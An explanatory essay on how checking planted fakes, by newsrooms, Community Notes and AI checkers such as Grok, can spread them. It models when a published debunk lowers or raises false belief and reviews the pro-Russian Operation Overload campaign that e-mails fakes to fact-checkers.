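# When checking a claim spreads it: the amplification costs of automated verification

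## Who checks claims, and how a check can carry one further

Fact-checking means establishing whether a public claim, image or video is true and publishing the answer. The usual product is a debunk, a published explanation of why a particular claim is false. A debunk has to describe the claim, so it can bring that claim to people who had never heard it. For this reason, some influence campaigns try to get their own fabrications checked.

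One such fabrication used footage of a Polish woman's arrest, which the city police of Gdansk, in Poland, had put on YouTube in 2021. Someone later cut the footage into a fake news report under the Euronews logo, about a Ukrainian refugee who had supposedly opened a beauty salon where mosquito bites made the customers thin. In *Operation Overload*, Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues (2024) traced the footage and tied the video to a pro-Russian campaign that sends fakes to newsrooms and asks for a check, both to use up the staff's time and to get the stories into print. Russian media, Telegram channels and bots on X spread the clip. Ukraine's national news agency, Ukrinform, debunked it in *Russian propaganda fakes Euronews, BR24 videos to discredit Ukrainian refugees in Europe*. The article pointed out that the video appeared nowhere on Euronews' own channels, that no Polish outlet had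 reported such a fraud, and that police had arrested the woman for setting fire to a gallery's doors. But it first retold the fake story in full, including the cellulite treatment, the allergic customers and the million zlotys in takings. It then did the same for a fake about a Ukrainian forger in Germany and ended by mentioning a third, about an arson at a DNA centre in California, so a reader who knew only one of the stories would learn two more.

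The salon video is a planted fake: false material that a campaign makes or places so that others will check, discuss or repeat it.

### Professionals, volunteers and machines

Fact-checking organisations have multiplied since the early 2000s. Cardiff University's *Facing the Truth* describes a "debunking turn" in their work. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, paid partner organisations to verify posts on its platforms rather than political claims, and fact-checkers became something like outside moderators. This shift matters for planted fakes because a campaign can manufacture a viral-looking post far more easily than a minister's speech.

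In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end these partnerships in the United States and rely on notes from users instead. The programme closed there that April, as heise online reported in *Meta ends fact-checking in the USA on Monday*. Many of the Meta-supported programmes outside the United States were still running in June 2026, "at least for now", according to Jacobson (2026) in *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*.

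The Duke Reporters' Lab, a research centre that has tracked the field since 2014, publishes the standard count of fact-checking projects. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 projects on 1 June 2026, down from 441 at the end of 2025 and a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten projects opened in 2025 and more than thirty stopped. The total has fallen about 6% from its peak but is still more than double the roughly 180 projects at the end of 2016.

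The count probably overstates the field's health, though, because a project that loses half its staff still counts as one project. The International Fact-Checking Network, the field's main professional association, surveyed 141 member organisations in February 2026. In its *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 38.3% of them reported cutting full-time staff during 2025, and 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees. Meta's programme still supplied 34.3% of the average organisation's revenue. If Meta left the remaining countries too, the damage would likely be much greater than any the census has recorded so far.

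Volunteers do a second kind of checking through Community Notes, X's system in which users write and rate short corrections to posts. Meta has adopted the same idea. A note appears under a post only if people from different political camps rate it well. The Prindle Institute (2025) cites a finding by the Poynter Institute, a journalism non-profit, that fewer than 10% of the notes users drafted on X ended up on posts.

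AI checkers are language models or agents that answer verification requests, which are messages asking a person or a system whether a claim, image or video is true. Many of these exchanges are private, between one user and a chatbot, but others are public. On X, a user can tag Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, under someone else's post and ask whether the post is true. Thousands of users had done so by May 2025, according to DW's *How trustworthy are AI fact checks?* (2025). DW also cites a survey in which 27% of Americans had used AI tools in place of a search engine, but that figure covers every sort of question, so it is only weak evidence of how often people use a chatbot to check a rumour.

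These checkers are no longer clearly separate. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 53.3% of organisations have built AI tools into their work, mostly for research and translation, and 62.8% do not block AI companies' crawlers, so chatbots can use their debunks as sources.

### Attention cost and exposure cost

Checking a planted fake can do harm in two ways, and a remedy for one can make the other worse.

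Attention cost is the staff time or computing that goes to one request and could have gone to another claim. SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE* collected accounts of it from fact-checkers in Southeast Europe who had received the campaign's e-mails. Staff at Faktograf, in Croatia, took the first few for genuine enquiries. Darvin Murić, of the Montenegrin outlet Raskrinkavanje, said that "every wasted minute could have been spent much more productively", although the e-mails never disrupted the newsroom as a whole. Staff at these outlets learned to recognise and ignore the messages, which then took up less of their time. A wasted day matters more to a small team. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 35.5% of organisations had between one and five full-time employees, and in a team of five, one person who spends a day checking a claim about a mosquito salon uses a fifth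 of that day's capacity.

Exposure cost is the harm done when a check introduces a false claim to people who had not met it. It depends heavily on how far the claim had already travelled. Ukrinform gave no viewing figures for the salon video, so readers can't tell from its article whether the debunk mostly reached people who had already seen the fake. In a more recent case, an account on X posted another false Euronews report on 14 August 2026, claiming that a Ukrainian soldier had shot three NATO servicemen during an exercise in Latvia. Latvia's armed forces denied it the same day. *Fake Euronews video invents deadly shooting by Ukrainian soldier at NATO exercise* (Paternoster, 2026) debunked the clip on 7 September, by which time it had drawn more than two million views. The case for correcting such a widely seen story in public was strong, and if anything the correction was late.

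Even a count of two million views can mislead. Exposure depends on organic reach, the number of real people who saw a post, excluding bots and bought views. Before the 2024 American election, the DFRLab, which investigates online influence operations, examined a set of videos alleging election fraud. None had passed 7,000 views, and some of the posts had more than a hundred likes and reposts. *Chinese bot network is amplifying Russian disinformation about the US election* (2024) reports that nearly all of those likes and reposts appeared to come from a bot network. An editor who took the engagement at face value would have thought the videos were becoming popular.

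Newsrooms know that checking a claim can expose more people to it, and they try to limit this, with mixed results. Matryoshka, as researchers call the bot network that pushes such fakes on X, was still active in late November 2026, according to Euronews' *Matryoshka disinformation campaign takes aim at Spain's election* (2026). In September the network had posted sixteen videos in which American celebrities, under a CNN logo, appeared to denounce the Democratic Party as criminals and paedophiles. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) withheld links to the posts to avoid spreading them, but the outlet put the slur in its headline, in quotation marks, and named the celebrities. Leaving out links makes the videos harder to reach, but readers still see the accusation.

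### Seeing, believing and passing on

Arguments about whether fact-checks "spread" falsehoods often fail to distinguish between seeing a claim, believing it, and passing it on. None of these guarantees the others. Many people who read about the mosquito salon probably laughed at it, and some of them probably told a friend because it was absurd.

*As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cameron Martel and David Rand measured belief and sharing separately. They showed more than 14,000 Americans a mix of true and false headlines and asked them either whether they believed the headlines or whether they would share them. Half of the participants saw warning labels on the false headlines. The labels cut belief in false headlines by nearly 28% and willingness to share them by roughly 25%. Among participants with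 little trust in fact-checkers, willingness to share still fell by more than 16%.

These are good results for labels, but they don't address exposure. The experimenters showed everyone the headlines, so seeing was fixed in advance and only the other two could change. Labels and Community Notes on social media work in much the same way, because they appear on the false post itself and their readers already have the claim in front of them. A stand-alone article, by contrast, has its own headline, its own place in search results and its own audience, part of which has never come across the original. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 62% of organisations reported more readers in 2025 than the year before, and this growth increases both the good a well-chosen debunk can do and the harm a badly chosen one can do.

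So a check can lower the share of readers who believe a claim while raising the number of people who have heard it. Whether the check does more harm than good depends on how many people who first hear the claim through the check believe or repeat it, and on how many existing believers the check reaches.

### What automation changes

When checking a claim takes a morning, an editor has a reason to ask whether the claim deserves a check. An AI checker answers in seconds and costs very little, so that reason mostly goes away. This benefits the person asking. Ryan counts fact-checking projects in 70 languages, and someone with a local rumour in another language can now get some kind of answer.

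An AI checker can also produce more public statements about a claim than a fact-checking organisation would. Suppose fifty people ask about the same clip. If they e-mail a fact-checking organisation, it publishes one article or nothing. If they instead tag an AI checker under fifty posts, their questions are public, and the checker writes fifty public replies, each of which usually has to name the claim in order to judge it.

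How much a check adds to people's exposure to false claims depends heavily on where they read the answer. In a private chat it adds almost no exposure, because the person asking has already seen the claim, unless the answer introduces other falsehoods. In a public thread it also adds little, because most readers will have seen the disputed post just above the reply. Exposure grows when a reply circulates without its thread, through a feed, a search result or a screenshot, and when a campaign requests checks in order to generate replies.

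AI checkers also lack the safeguard that keeps most drafted Community Notes from being published. In a March 2025 test reported by DW, researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked chatbots to identify the source of excerpts from news articles. ChatGPT got 134 of 200 wrong and never declined to answer. Today's models are far better, so that error rate no longer applies, and they may also be more willing to decline. But a public checker that answers whenever somebody tags it effectively lets the person asking decide whether a check is published.

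People may be treating these systems as substitutes. Glauser cites a study by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and Rand in which submissions to Community Notes fell substantially at about the time the Grok bot launched on X, in early March 2025. The timing alone doesn't show that the bot caused the drop. If users are switching, they are moving from a system that withholds most corrections to one that publishes nearly all of them.

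An automated answer can also become the source for another public statement. In June 2026 the newsletter Indicator reported that the entrepreneur Kim Dotcom had posted an image on X with the false claim that the American embassy in Kyiv was being evacuated. A Community Note said the picture was old and cited a Grok reply, but the picture was AI-generated. The note was right to dispute the post but gave the wrong reason, even though it had passed a human rating system.

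### Other terms

The illusory truth effect is the tendency to judge a statement truer after meeting it before. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that the campaign exploited it. Three of its videos, all under the name of The Times of Israel, carried the accusation that Ukrainian scammers had defrauded Israelis, each time with a different sum. The worry is that a debunk adds to the effect by exposing people to the statement again. The backfire effect is a separate and stronger idea, that a correction leaves people believing the false claim more than they would have without it. Exposure can do harm without any backfire if the reader is new to the claim and the correction doesn't stick.

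A data void is a search topic with little reliable material, so poor sources fill the results. Planted fakes tend to create data voids because nobody else has written about an event that never happened. Martel told Glauser that AI can be very helpful with myths that others have already debunked but fails with breaking news. A newly invented story poses much the same problem, because a chatbot that searches the web for it may find only the campaign's own copies. This is the best argument for debunking even obscure fakes. The debunking article exposes some readers to the claim, but it also gives later searchers and AI checkers a reliable source.

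Claim matching means recognising that a new request concerns a claim that someone has already checked. It saves attention, and it can limit the claim's exposure if the answer points to an existing debunk instead of producing another. It has to work across different wordings and languages. On 29 February 2024 the campaign e-mailed the same story, about striking farmers attacking offices linked to Ukraine, in both Russian and English. The next step, triage, is deciding which requests to answer, in what form, and which answers to publish.

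## Theory: when a published check lowers false belief and when it raises it

A published check can create believers as well as remove them, and simple arithmetic shows which effect is larger. Suppose a check reaches R people, and a share q of them had already seen the false claim. Among those who had seen it, a fraction b1 stop believing it. Among the rest, a fraction b0 come away believing it, because they read only the headline, distrust the outlet, or later remember the story and forget the verdict. The change in the number of believers is

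(1 − q) × R × b0 − q × R × b1

The first term is the number of believers the check creates, and the second is the number it removes. Publishing lowers false belief when q is above b0 / (b0 + b1). This condition doesn't depend on R, so for a given q, a larger audience makes the check's effect larger but can't change whether it lowers or raises false belief.

Take b1 = 0.25 and b0 = 0.02. These values are illustrative, and experiments on readers have tried to measure both. The break-even q is then 0.02 / 0.27, or about 7%. For a check with 500,000 readers, the result depends on how many of them had seen the fake:

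| Readers who had seen the fake | q | Believers created | Believers removed | Net change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 0.6% | 9,940 | 750 | +9,190 |
| 37,000 | 7.4% | 9,260 | 9,250 | +10 |
| 200,000 | 40% | 6,000 | 50,000 | −44,000 |

An editor who thinks 200,000 of these readers have seen the fake expects a published check to reduce the number of believers by 44,000. If only 3,000 have seen it, the check instead adds 9,190 believers.

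The possible gain in this example is much larger than the possible loss, though, so some doubt about a fake's reach is not a good enough reason for an editor to stay silent. If the reach is either 3,000 or 200,000, publishing is the better choice whenever the larger figure has at least a 17% chance of being right. It is hard to judge whether the chance is that high when a campaign inflates its numbers.

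The break-even point depends only on the ratio of b0 to b1. With b1 still at 0.25, increasing b0 to 0.1 raises it to 29%, and cutting b0 to 0.002 lowers it below 1%. If b0 is zero, exposure adds no false belief, and any check that persuades even one existing believer helps. A true backfire effect would make b1 negative, and then no value of q could justify publishing. Much of the dispute over amplification is therefore about the size of b0.

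b1 also has a ceiling, because a correction can't change the minds of people who never believed the claim. If only 4% of the people who saw the mosquito-salon video believed it, b1 is at most 0.04, and with b0 at 0.02 the break-even q is at least a third. For a story that absurd, b0 is probably lower too, so the true break-even q is unknown.

### The fake's audience and the check's audience

Editors rarely know q. They usually have a view count for the fake, but that doesn't measure q, because most people who see a fake never see the check. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, cite a study of the 2016 American election in which fewer than 3% of the people exposed to a misleading article also read the matching fact-check.

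If about 3% of the people who saw the fake read the check, the 37,000 readers needed to break even correspond to about 1.2 million people who saw the fake. If a clip had two million views, each from a different real person, about 60,000 of those people would read the check, q would be 12%, and the check would reduce the number of believers by a net 6,200. If bots supplied half of the views, q would be 6% and the same check would add a net 1,900 believers. Near the break-even point, an editor who overestimates organic reach by a factor of two can therefore make the wrong decision.

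The form of the check also matters. A note attached to the false post has a q close to 1 even if only three hundred people saw the post, while a newspaper article about the same post may have a q close to zero. For an obscure fake, a note may therefore be better than an article. *Locating Debunkers for Rumor Mitigation in Directed Networks* (2026) models a correction that starts with recruited users and spreads through the people who receive it. Its effectiveness depends on reaching enough of the people exposed to the rumour.

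### Warnings and silence

The formula so far leaves out the new readers who would have seen the fake later anyway, whom the check may protect. Let p be the share of new readers who would have seen it later, and m the fraction of those who would have believed it without a warning. The check then prevents false belief in a share p × m of new readers, so b0 in the formula becomes b0 − p × m. If m is 0.4, again for illustration, exposing new readers causes no net increase in false belief once p reaches 5%. Even the check in the first row of the table, with its 3,000 previously exposed readers, becomes worth publishing when p is just under 5%.

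This calculation assumes that the warning lasts. In the simulations in *Who should fight the spread of fake news?* (2024), agents who start out knowing the truth can "unlearn" it once a conspiring source enters the network. When that source pushes hard, even very strong debunking restores only modest levels of truthfulness. So p × m is better read as an upper limit on what a warning can do.

Timing changes both p and q. Wack and colleagues followed 135 false, misleading or unsubstantiated rumours about the 2022 American midterms on Twitter, searched Google for fact-checks of each, and found them for 63 (47%). The median check came out four days after the rumour first appeared, and on average 79% of a rumour's posts were already online by then. A check that late mostly corrects people who have already seen the rumour. An early check mostly warns people who haven't, and a campaign that sends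 a newsroom a new fake is asking for a check when q is lowest.

For a planted fake, p also depends on what other newsrooms do. Suppose twenty of them receive the same e-mail, and each expects some of the others to publish. Each can reasonably argue that its readers will hear the story anyway, so a warning is worthwhile. If they all publish for this reason, they create most of the exposure that their warnings were meant to counter.

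Not publishing a check can also do harm, as in the last row of the table, where the editor's silence leaves 50,000 people believing something false. Silence about one claim can mislead people when a checker labels others. Cisternas and Vásquez (2022), in *Misinformation in Social Media*, cite an experiment in which labels on some false articles led users to think the unlabelled ones were more accurate. In the model in *Endogenous Attention and the Spread of False News (Extended Cut)* (2024), a platform that flags only some false stories can end up with more of them in circulation than if readers had no way to tell them from true ones. This is a problem mainly for checkers whose users expect them to cover everything. Users probably infer nothing when a small fact-checking team never mentions a rumour, but they might when a chatbot judges nine posts and declines to judge the tenth.

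### How a few fakes fill a queue

Attention cost, by contrast, arises before anyone decides whether to publish. If a fake takes ten minutes to make and four hours to check, five people working eight-hour days can finish ten checks a day, while one person working the same hours can make 48 fakes.

A campaign can overwhelm the team with far fewer than 48 fakes. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and a single line, the average time from request to finished check is 1 / (capacity − arrivals). If the team can do ten checks a day and receives eight genuine requests, a request takes half a day. One planted fake a day doubles that to a full day. With two a day, which take the campaign twenty minutes, the backlog grows without limit.

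Real newsrooms don't answer requests in order. Fact-checkers interviewed for *Misinformation as a harm* (2023) described moving on when a claim takes too long and returning to it after the easier ones. This gives newsrooms some protection against a hard fake holding up other checks, but it also means that the hardest fakes go unchecked for longest. Repeated fakes should take less work, provided that staff can find the earlier checks. *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023) recounts an earlier study of a newsroom without a dedicated fact-checking team, in which the researchers concluded that tools should show which checks people have already done and who did them.

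Sorting claims by appearance is less reliable now that language models write the fakes. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven models produce 5,880 misleading articles and scored them on features that fact-checkers use to choose claims, such as specific checkable statements, potential harm and credible-looking sources. The invented articles tended to combine real institutions with made-up experts, and many looked worth checking. A language model calibrated against two human annotators assigned the scores, so they show how such articles look on a first reading but don't establish what a newsroom would do with them.

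Huang and colleagues also found that an article cost an average of 1.45 US cents to generate and 17.86 cents for an AI agent to check, about twelve times as much. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for the most expensive generating model to 169 for the cheapest. Human checking costs far more. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), annotators verified claims from scratch at about $7.50 each, which would pay for roughly five hundred generated articles. Those claims came from chatbot answers, so the figure is only a rough guide to the cost of checking a planted fake.

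### If checking cost nothing

If the cost of a check fell towards zero, capacity would exceed any number of requests and the queue would disappear. An agent that searches the web still couldn't settle some fakes, because the evidence is not always public, but staff time would no longer be the main constraint.

The harm from exposure would remain, because the break-even formula has no term for the cost of checking, but people could publish more checks. Suppose an AI checker posts public answers about a thousand obscure fakes, and each answer reaches 500 people, 1% of whom had seen the fake. With the same illustrative values, the answers together create 9,900 believers and remove 1,250, a net increase of 8,650. That is nearly as bad as the worst case in the table, yet the effect of each answer is too small for anyone to notice.

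Once checks are free, cost no longer filters out trivial claims, so a checker needs to decide separately which checks to publish. When a checker privately answers a genuine question, R and q are both 1, so the answer exposes no one new to the claim. A sensible policy would then be to check nearly everything but publish far fewer of the results.

### Aiming just above the threshold

A view threshold is the obvious rule for deciding when to publish a check, and an adversary who knows the threshold can trigger publication by buying views. Suppose a newsroom publishes a check whenever a fake passes 1.25 million views, slightly above the earlier break-even figure. A campaign has a video that 10,000 real people have seen. At an illustrative price of one dollar per thousand views, it can buy the missing 1.24 million for $1,240. If the check reaches 500,000 people, including 3% of the video's real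 viewers, it adds about 9,900 believers, at a cost to the campaign of roughly thirteen cents each.

Buying three million views would waste money, so planted fakes should cluster just above the threshold. An editor who follows the rule also has the least reason to be suspicious of fakes in that range. If someone recorded the figures, a cluster there could be a useful warning sign.

Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (2015) models it as a game in which one player, the Jury, announces a rule and the other, the Contestant, alters an input to gain acceptance while limiting the cost of the change. According to *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), people in such games manipulate their inputs as long as doing so costs less than they gain. A newsroom can therefore raise the campaign's costs, for example by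 estimating organic reach instead of trusting the view counter, or reduce its gain by correcting a fake in a form that few new people will see. Estimating organic reach reduces the exposure that checking gives a fake, but it takes more staff time.

Keeping the threshold secret helps less than one might expect. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) found that hiding a fixed rule loses its advantage once the people subject to it pool their observations. A campaign that sends many fakes to many newsrooms can do this easily by tracking which ones produce articles. Randomising the rule keeps its advantage, and a mix of two rules captured most of the benefit. But a newsroom that publishes partly at random will sometimes leave a widely believed fake uncorrected, and would struggle to explain that to readers. Randomising only near the threshold makes more sense, because publishing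 and silence have similar expected results there.

Openness about policy can work well against a different kind of opponent. Yang, Li and Zhu (2023), in *Designing Policies for Truth*, model a platform, a content creator and a user, and find that the platform's best policy is to tell users fully how accurate the content is. The prospect of an honest tag pushes the creator to put more effort into accuracy, but only if the creator wants to avoid a bad tag. A campaign that plants fakes to get them debunked wants the bad tag, so the same prospect encourages it to plant them.

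### Verification in a network of rumours

The calculations above cover a single check. In *Debunking Rumors in Networks*, Merlino, Pin and Tabasso (2023) study the long-run outcome when a truth and a rumour spread by word of mouth and people can verify what they hear. Their main conclusion is that the best policies encourage people to verify, which seems to favour answering every verification request.

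In their model, half the population is inclined to believe the truth and half the rumour. Everyone starts out unaware of the question. Someone who hears either message learns that there is a debate and decides how much effort to put into verifying. Those who succeed learn the truth for certain, while those who fail adopt whichever view their group favours. People then repeat their opinion to those they meet and never revise it. People die at a steady rate, and unaware newcomers replace them.

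Let h be the rate at which people successfully verify messages that go against their bias, ℓ the rate for messages that fit it, and β the share of meetings that take place within one's own group. In the long run, the ratio of people who hold the truth to people who hold the rumour is

(1 + h) / (1 − h) − 2β(h − ℓ) / (1 − h)

If people mix evenly (β = 0.5) and verify only unwelcome messages (ℓ = 0), the ratio of people who hold the truth to people who believe the rumour simplifies to 1 / (1 − h). If they successfully verify half of those messages, two people hold the truth for every one who believes the rumour, and if they successfully verify 80%, five do.

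In this model, the rumour survives alongside the truth whenever verification takes any effort. Faster communication spreads both equally, so their ratio doesn't change. A one-off information campaign has no lasting effect on the ratio, but making verification easier shifts it towards the truth. Merlino and colleagues use this to interpret Facebook's decision in 2017 to replace its "disputed" flags with links to fact-checks. On their reading, a flag only adds another message, while a link makes verification easier. They add that if verification takes time, a large volume of messages could make it harder for readers, as in the queue problem, and so help the rumour.

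The model gives quite different results for a single debunk of a planted fake. People in the model never revise an opinion, so a correction can't win back anyone who already believes the rumour, and b1 is zero. A debunk also makes unaware people aware of the debate, and those who lean towards the rumour and fail to verify end up believing it. With h at one half, a hundred unaware people who hear the truth become 75 who hold it and 25 who believe the rumour. In the terms used above, b0 is 0.25 and the break-even q is 100%. By that measure, no debunk would be worth publishing unless its evidence were good enough to push h close to 1.

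Merlino and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, because they count benefits differently. In their model, a person who holds the truth gains, while a misinformed person is no worse off than an unaware one. That is reasonable for their example of HIV and AIDS, where knowing the truth can change what someone does. It fits planted fakes badly, because someone who had never heard of the invented shooting in Latvia gains almost nothing from learning that it didn't happen.

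The effect of a published check also depends heavily on what people do with a message they dislike and haven't verified. A follow-up paper, *Optimal Verification of (Mis)Information in Networks* (Merlino and Tabasso, 2022), assumes that people ignore it. A debunk then can't turn an unaware reader into a believer, so b0 is zero. According to Merlino and Tabasso, it is well documented that some people avoid unwelcome information and that others become more vocal about their position after a debunking. The theory alone therefore can't settle whether exposure does harm.

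In the follow-up, enough verification can eliminate a rumour. With moderately fast transmission and 30% of people inclined towards the truth, this requires about 29% of the population to verify what they hear. Merlino and Tabasso also find cases in which a planner should let some misinformation circulate, because people who check it learn a truth they would otherwise have missed. This again assumes that the truth is worth knowing for its own sake, and they find that eradicating the misinformation is the better policy when it does enough harm.

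Lowering the cost of verification can increase the share of false stories, even in ordinary markets for news. In Cisternas and Vásquez's model, the producers of fake stories respond to how users behave. When most users verify, a lower cost reduces the share of false stories. But in another possible equilibrium, some users verify and others share nothing, which lasts only while both choices leave users equally well off. If verifying costs 40% of what a user gains from sharing a true story, 60% of stories must be false for this to hold. If the cost falls to 20%, the share must rise to 80%.

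In Merlino and colleagues' model, a fake spreads only when users share it without verifying it, because nobody knowingly passes on a falsehood. A planted fake can also spread through the published check. The model also leaves out malevolent agents who keep creating new messages, as Merlino and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion. Their results describe a rumour that has circulated long enough for the ratio to settle, but a campaign can replace its story every week, and nobody has verified the new story when it first appears.

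## Investigations of campaigns that ask to be fact-checked

The mosquito-salon video is part of a long-running campaign in which the people who make the fakes also ask fact-checkers to check them. Investigators found different parts of the campaign, so it has three names. In January 2024 the news agency AFP and Antibot4Navalny, a group of Russian activists who track bots, described accounts on X that pressed newsrooms to investigate anti-Ukrainian fakes. They called the operation Matryoshka. CheckFirst, a Finnish software company, and its partner Reset Tech were following the same fakes on Telegram when they learned that fact-checkers were also receiving them by e-mail. They named the wider campaign Operation Overload. Microsoft calls it Storm-1679.

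### From Telegram to the inbox

Atanasova and colleagues describe four stages. Russian-language Telegram channels post a set of fakes that all support one story, and Kremlin-aligned websites republish them. Accounts on X then post the material and point newsrooms to it. Finally, someone e-mails fact-checkers links to the earlier posts and asks whether the story is true.

The Telegram stage can take seconds. In one case, three channels shared the same graffiti image within a second of one another, about fifteen seconds after someone first uploaded it. The move to X takes longer. VIGINUM's *Matriochka* (2024), a technical report by the French state service that monitors foreign digital interference, describes three fakes that reached X between 41 hours and nearly five days after they appeared on Telegram.

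On X, two or three accounts, the "seeders", post the fake within minutes of each other. Thirty to 45 minutes later, two or three other accounts begin replying to the latest posts of newsrooms and fact-checkers, sharing the seeded post and asking them to check it. They send a reply every 45 seconds on average for several hours, so one operation reaches between 50 and 150 targets. On 2 February 2024, for example, one account posted a fake film poster about President Zelenskyy, supposedly from DW. A few hours later, a second account started sharing it in replies to other users, and soon had posted 128 replies aimed at more than 140 organisations. Accounts swap roles from one operation to the next.

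VIGINUM thinks people probably ran these accounts by hand, because they made mistakes that software rarely makes. They pasted text meant for another account, and they seem to have confused a user called "lobs" with the magazine Le Nouvel Obs. They also approached the targets within each country in the same order, as if working down a list.

The e-mails come from Gmail accounts whose owners pose as concerned citizens and use subject lines such as "Please check". They arrive from Monday to Friday and stopped over the Ascension Day weekend in May 2024, so the senders seem to take Western public holidays off.

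This order of events makes a fake look widespread by the time a fact-checker hears of it. Someone who opens the e-mail and searches for the story will find Telegram posts, websites and X accounts that appear to confirm one another. Atanasova and colleagues call the mixing of formats "content amalgamation". For example, one X post combined a doctored photo of graffiti with a fabricated screenshot of the newspaper Le Parisien reporting on the graffiti, so a reader looking for a second source would have found another fake from the same campaign.

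Forensic software doesn't always show quickly whether a photo is fake. An image specialist at Ghent University ran 53 of the campaign's graffiti photos through several detection tools and found signs of forgery in 42, though in ten of those the signs were weak. To check the rest, a newsroom would have to find the wall or the original photograph.

### How large the campaign was in 2024

Twenty organisations gave CheckFirst and Reset Tech 221 e-mails. On X, the researchers identified a hundred accounts that had together targeted more than 800 organisations in over 75 countries, including over 200 accounts of fact-checking organisations. Journalists, news outlets and fact-checkers made up nearly 70% of the targets. Some targets were counted only because a reply on X also tags everyone mentioned in the original post. VIGINUM separately counted more than 500 targeted accounts and at least 90 operations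 between September 2023 and June 2024.

In *Operation Overload Activity Update September 2024*, Atanasova, Lesplingart and Kuster (2024) estimated that the campaign had sent 71,000 e-mails since January, which is the largest published figure and the least reliable. They obtained a list of 245 addresses that the operators used and multiplied that number by the number of e-mails CheckFirst had received. This works out at about 290 e-mails per address and assumes that everyone on the list got every message. The assumption is plausible, since recipients mostly reported identical e-mails, but the twenty organisations in the first study had supplied an average of only eleven each. They may have deleted or held back most of theirs, and the volume rose sharply during the Paris Olympics. Even so, 71,000 is probably closer to an upper limit than to the number of messages that were read.

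About 11% of the addresses belonged to named individuals. The others were general newsroom addresses, where a junior staff member or nobody might open the message.

### Two hundred and fifty articles

The most important finding about amplification is that Atanasova and colleagues found 250 articles by fact-checkers and established media about a sample of about fifty fakes, an average of five per fake. Some stories had dozens. They expected the total for all the fakes they had collected to be two or three times as high, though lower if their sample happened to contain the better-known ones. In CheckFirst's summary, they conclude from these articles that the operation achieved its goals in its first months.

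The count does not fully support that conclusion, because fact-checkers can find a fake on Telegram without any e-mail, and nobody has established how many of the 250 articles the requests prompted. Ukrainian and other Eastern European organisations, such as StopFake and Detector Media, were among the most active debunkers throughout. They routinely follow Russian-language channels and would probably have debunked many of these stories without the e-mails.

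The researchers also didn't measure two quantities in the break-even formula, R, the number of people a check reached, and q, the share of those people who had already seen the fake. They showed only that checks existed. The value of q probably varied a great deal with the language of the check. The fakes circulated first among Russian speakers on Telegram and other Russian platforms, so a debunk in Russian or Ukrainian had a fair chance of reaching people who knew the story. A French or German article about the same fake probably introduced the story to nearly all of its readers.

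Duplicated work is a more certain problem. If twelve newsrooms each spend four hours on the same fake, 44 of the 48 hours repeat work that one newsroom has already done. Atanasova and colleagues found a clear tendency toward such duplication and thought it a poor use of research time, even if each newsroom had good reasons to cover a story its readers were asking about.

They also charted posts about a single fake over time. The posts peaked around when fact-checkers published their debunks, and then the promotion stopped. Weeks later the fake reappeared now and then, which the researchers read as a possible attempt to get more fact-checks. The halt would fit a campaign that wanted a debunk and stopped promoting the story once it had one. But one chart isn't enough to show whether the operators stopped for that reason, because the fake had been exposed, or because they had already planned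 to move on.

### What the senders want

The best direct evidence of intent is an exchange from February 2024. A journalist at CORRECTIV, a German investigative newsroom, answered one of the e-mails with an assessment of the stories. The sender replied from the same address, said they trusted CORRECTIV's judgement and asked whether its work could "be seen by as many people as possible".

Atanasova and colleagues treat this as proof that the operators want publicity even when it comes as a debunk. The reply does suggest that, because someone who planted a story to deceive people would ordinarily not want the debunk publicized. But the sender was posing as a concerned citizen and may have been trying to stay in character, since a real concerned citizen might have asked the same thing. It is also only one message, from one of the people working on a large operation.

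VIGINUM, by contrast, judged that the campaign's main aim was to discredit Western fact-checkers and media, including in public if they reacted to the fakes, and that finding an audience was secondary. It based this on how few people saw the posts. On 24 April 2024, the operators sent a fake mural in the style of the French street artist Lekto to 162 accounts on X. By 2 May, that operation had 720 views.

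Some of the fakes support this reading. One video, bearing the logo of the French outlet 20 Minutes, accused a France 24 journalist of commissioning the anti-Zelenskyy graffiti herself so that her team could blame Russia. Seven others credited invented investigations to Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group. The reading also fits VIGINUM's report that the campaign massively targeted outlets after they answered its requests or wrote about the fakes, with the aim of using up their capacity to investigate.

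Both teams think the fakes are also meant for a Russian audience. They appear first in Russian, on channels with Russian readers, and VIGINUM suggests that the operators then reuse them against Western targets with little extra effort. If so, a fake has already reached part of its intended audience before any Western newsroom hears about it, and the operation still serves a purpose even if newsrooms ignore the e-mail.

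These aims can coexist, but they call for somewhat different responses. Ignoring a request saves time and denies the story publicity. But if the senders mainly want to damage fact-checkers' reputations, they would most like a mistaken verdict. Atanasova and colleagues add that a hedged verdict, such as "partially true", gives the campaign something to quote.

### Growth in 2025

By June 2025, Atanasova and colleagues had recorded over 700 more e-mails and nearly 600 different fakes since the previous September. The fakes now impersonated more than 180 people and institutions. Their first study had collected about 250 fakes over nine months, so output had more than doubled, although better monitoring may explain some of the increase. The e-mail count is weaker evidence of growth because it depends on how many recipients forward their messages.

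Cheap generative AI helped the campaign make fake videos. WIRED's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* describes one in which a cloned voice made a woman appear to discuss the German elections, when the original footage was about something else. The campaign used more than 600 Telegram channels, along with bots on X and Bluesky. In May it also started posting on TikTok, where videos from thirteen accounts drew three million views before the platform demoted them.

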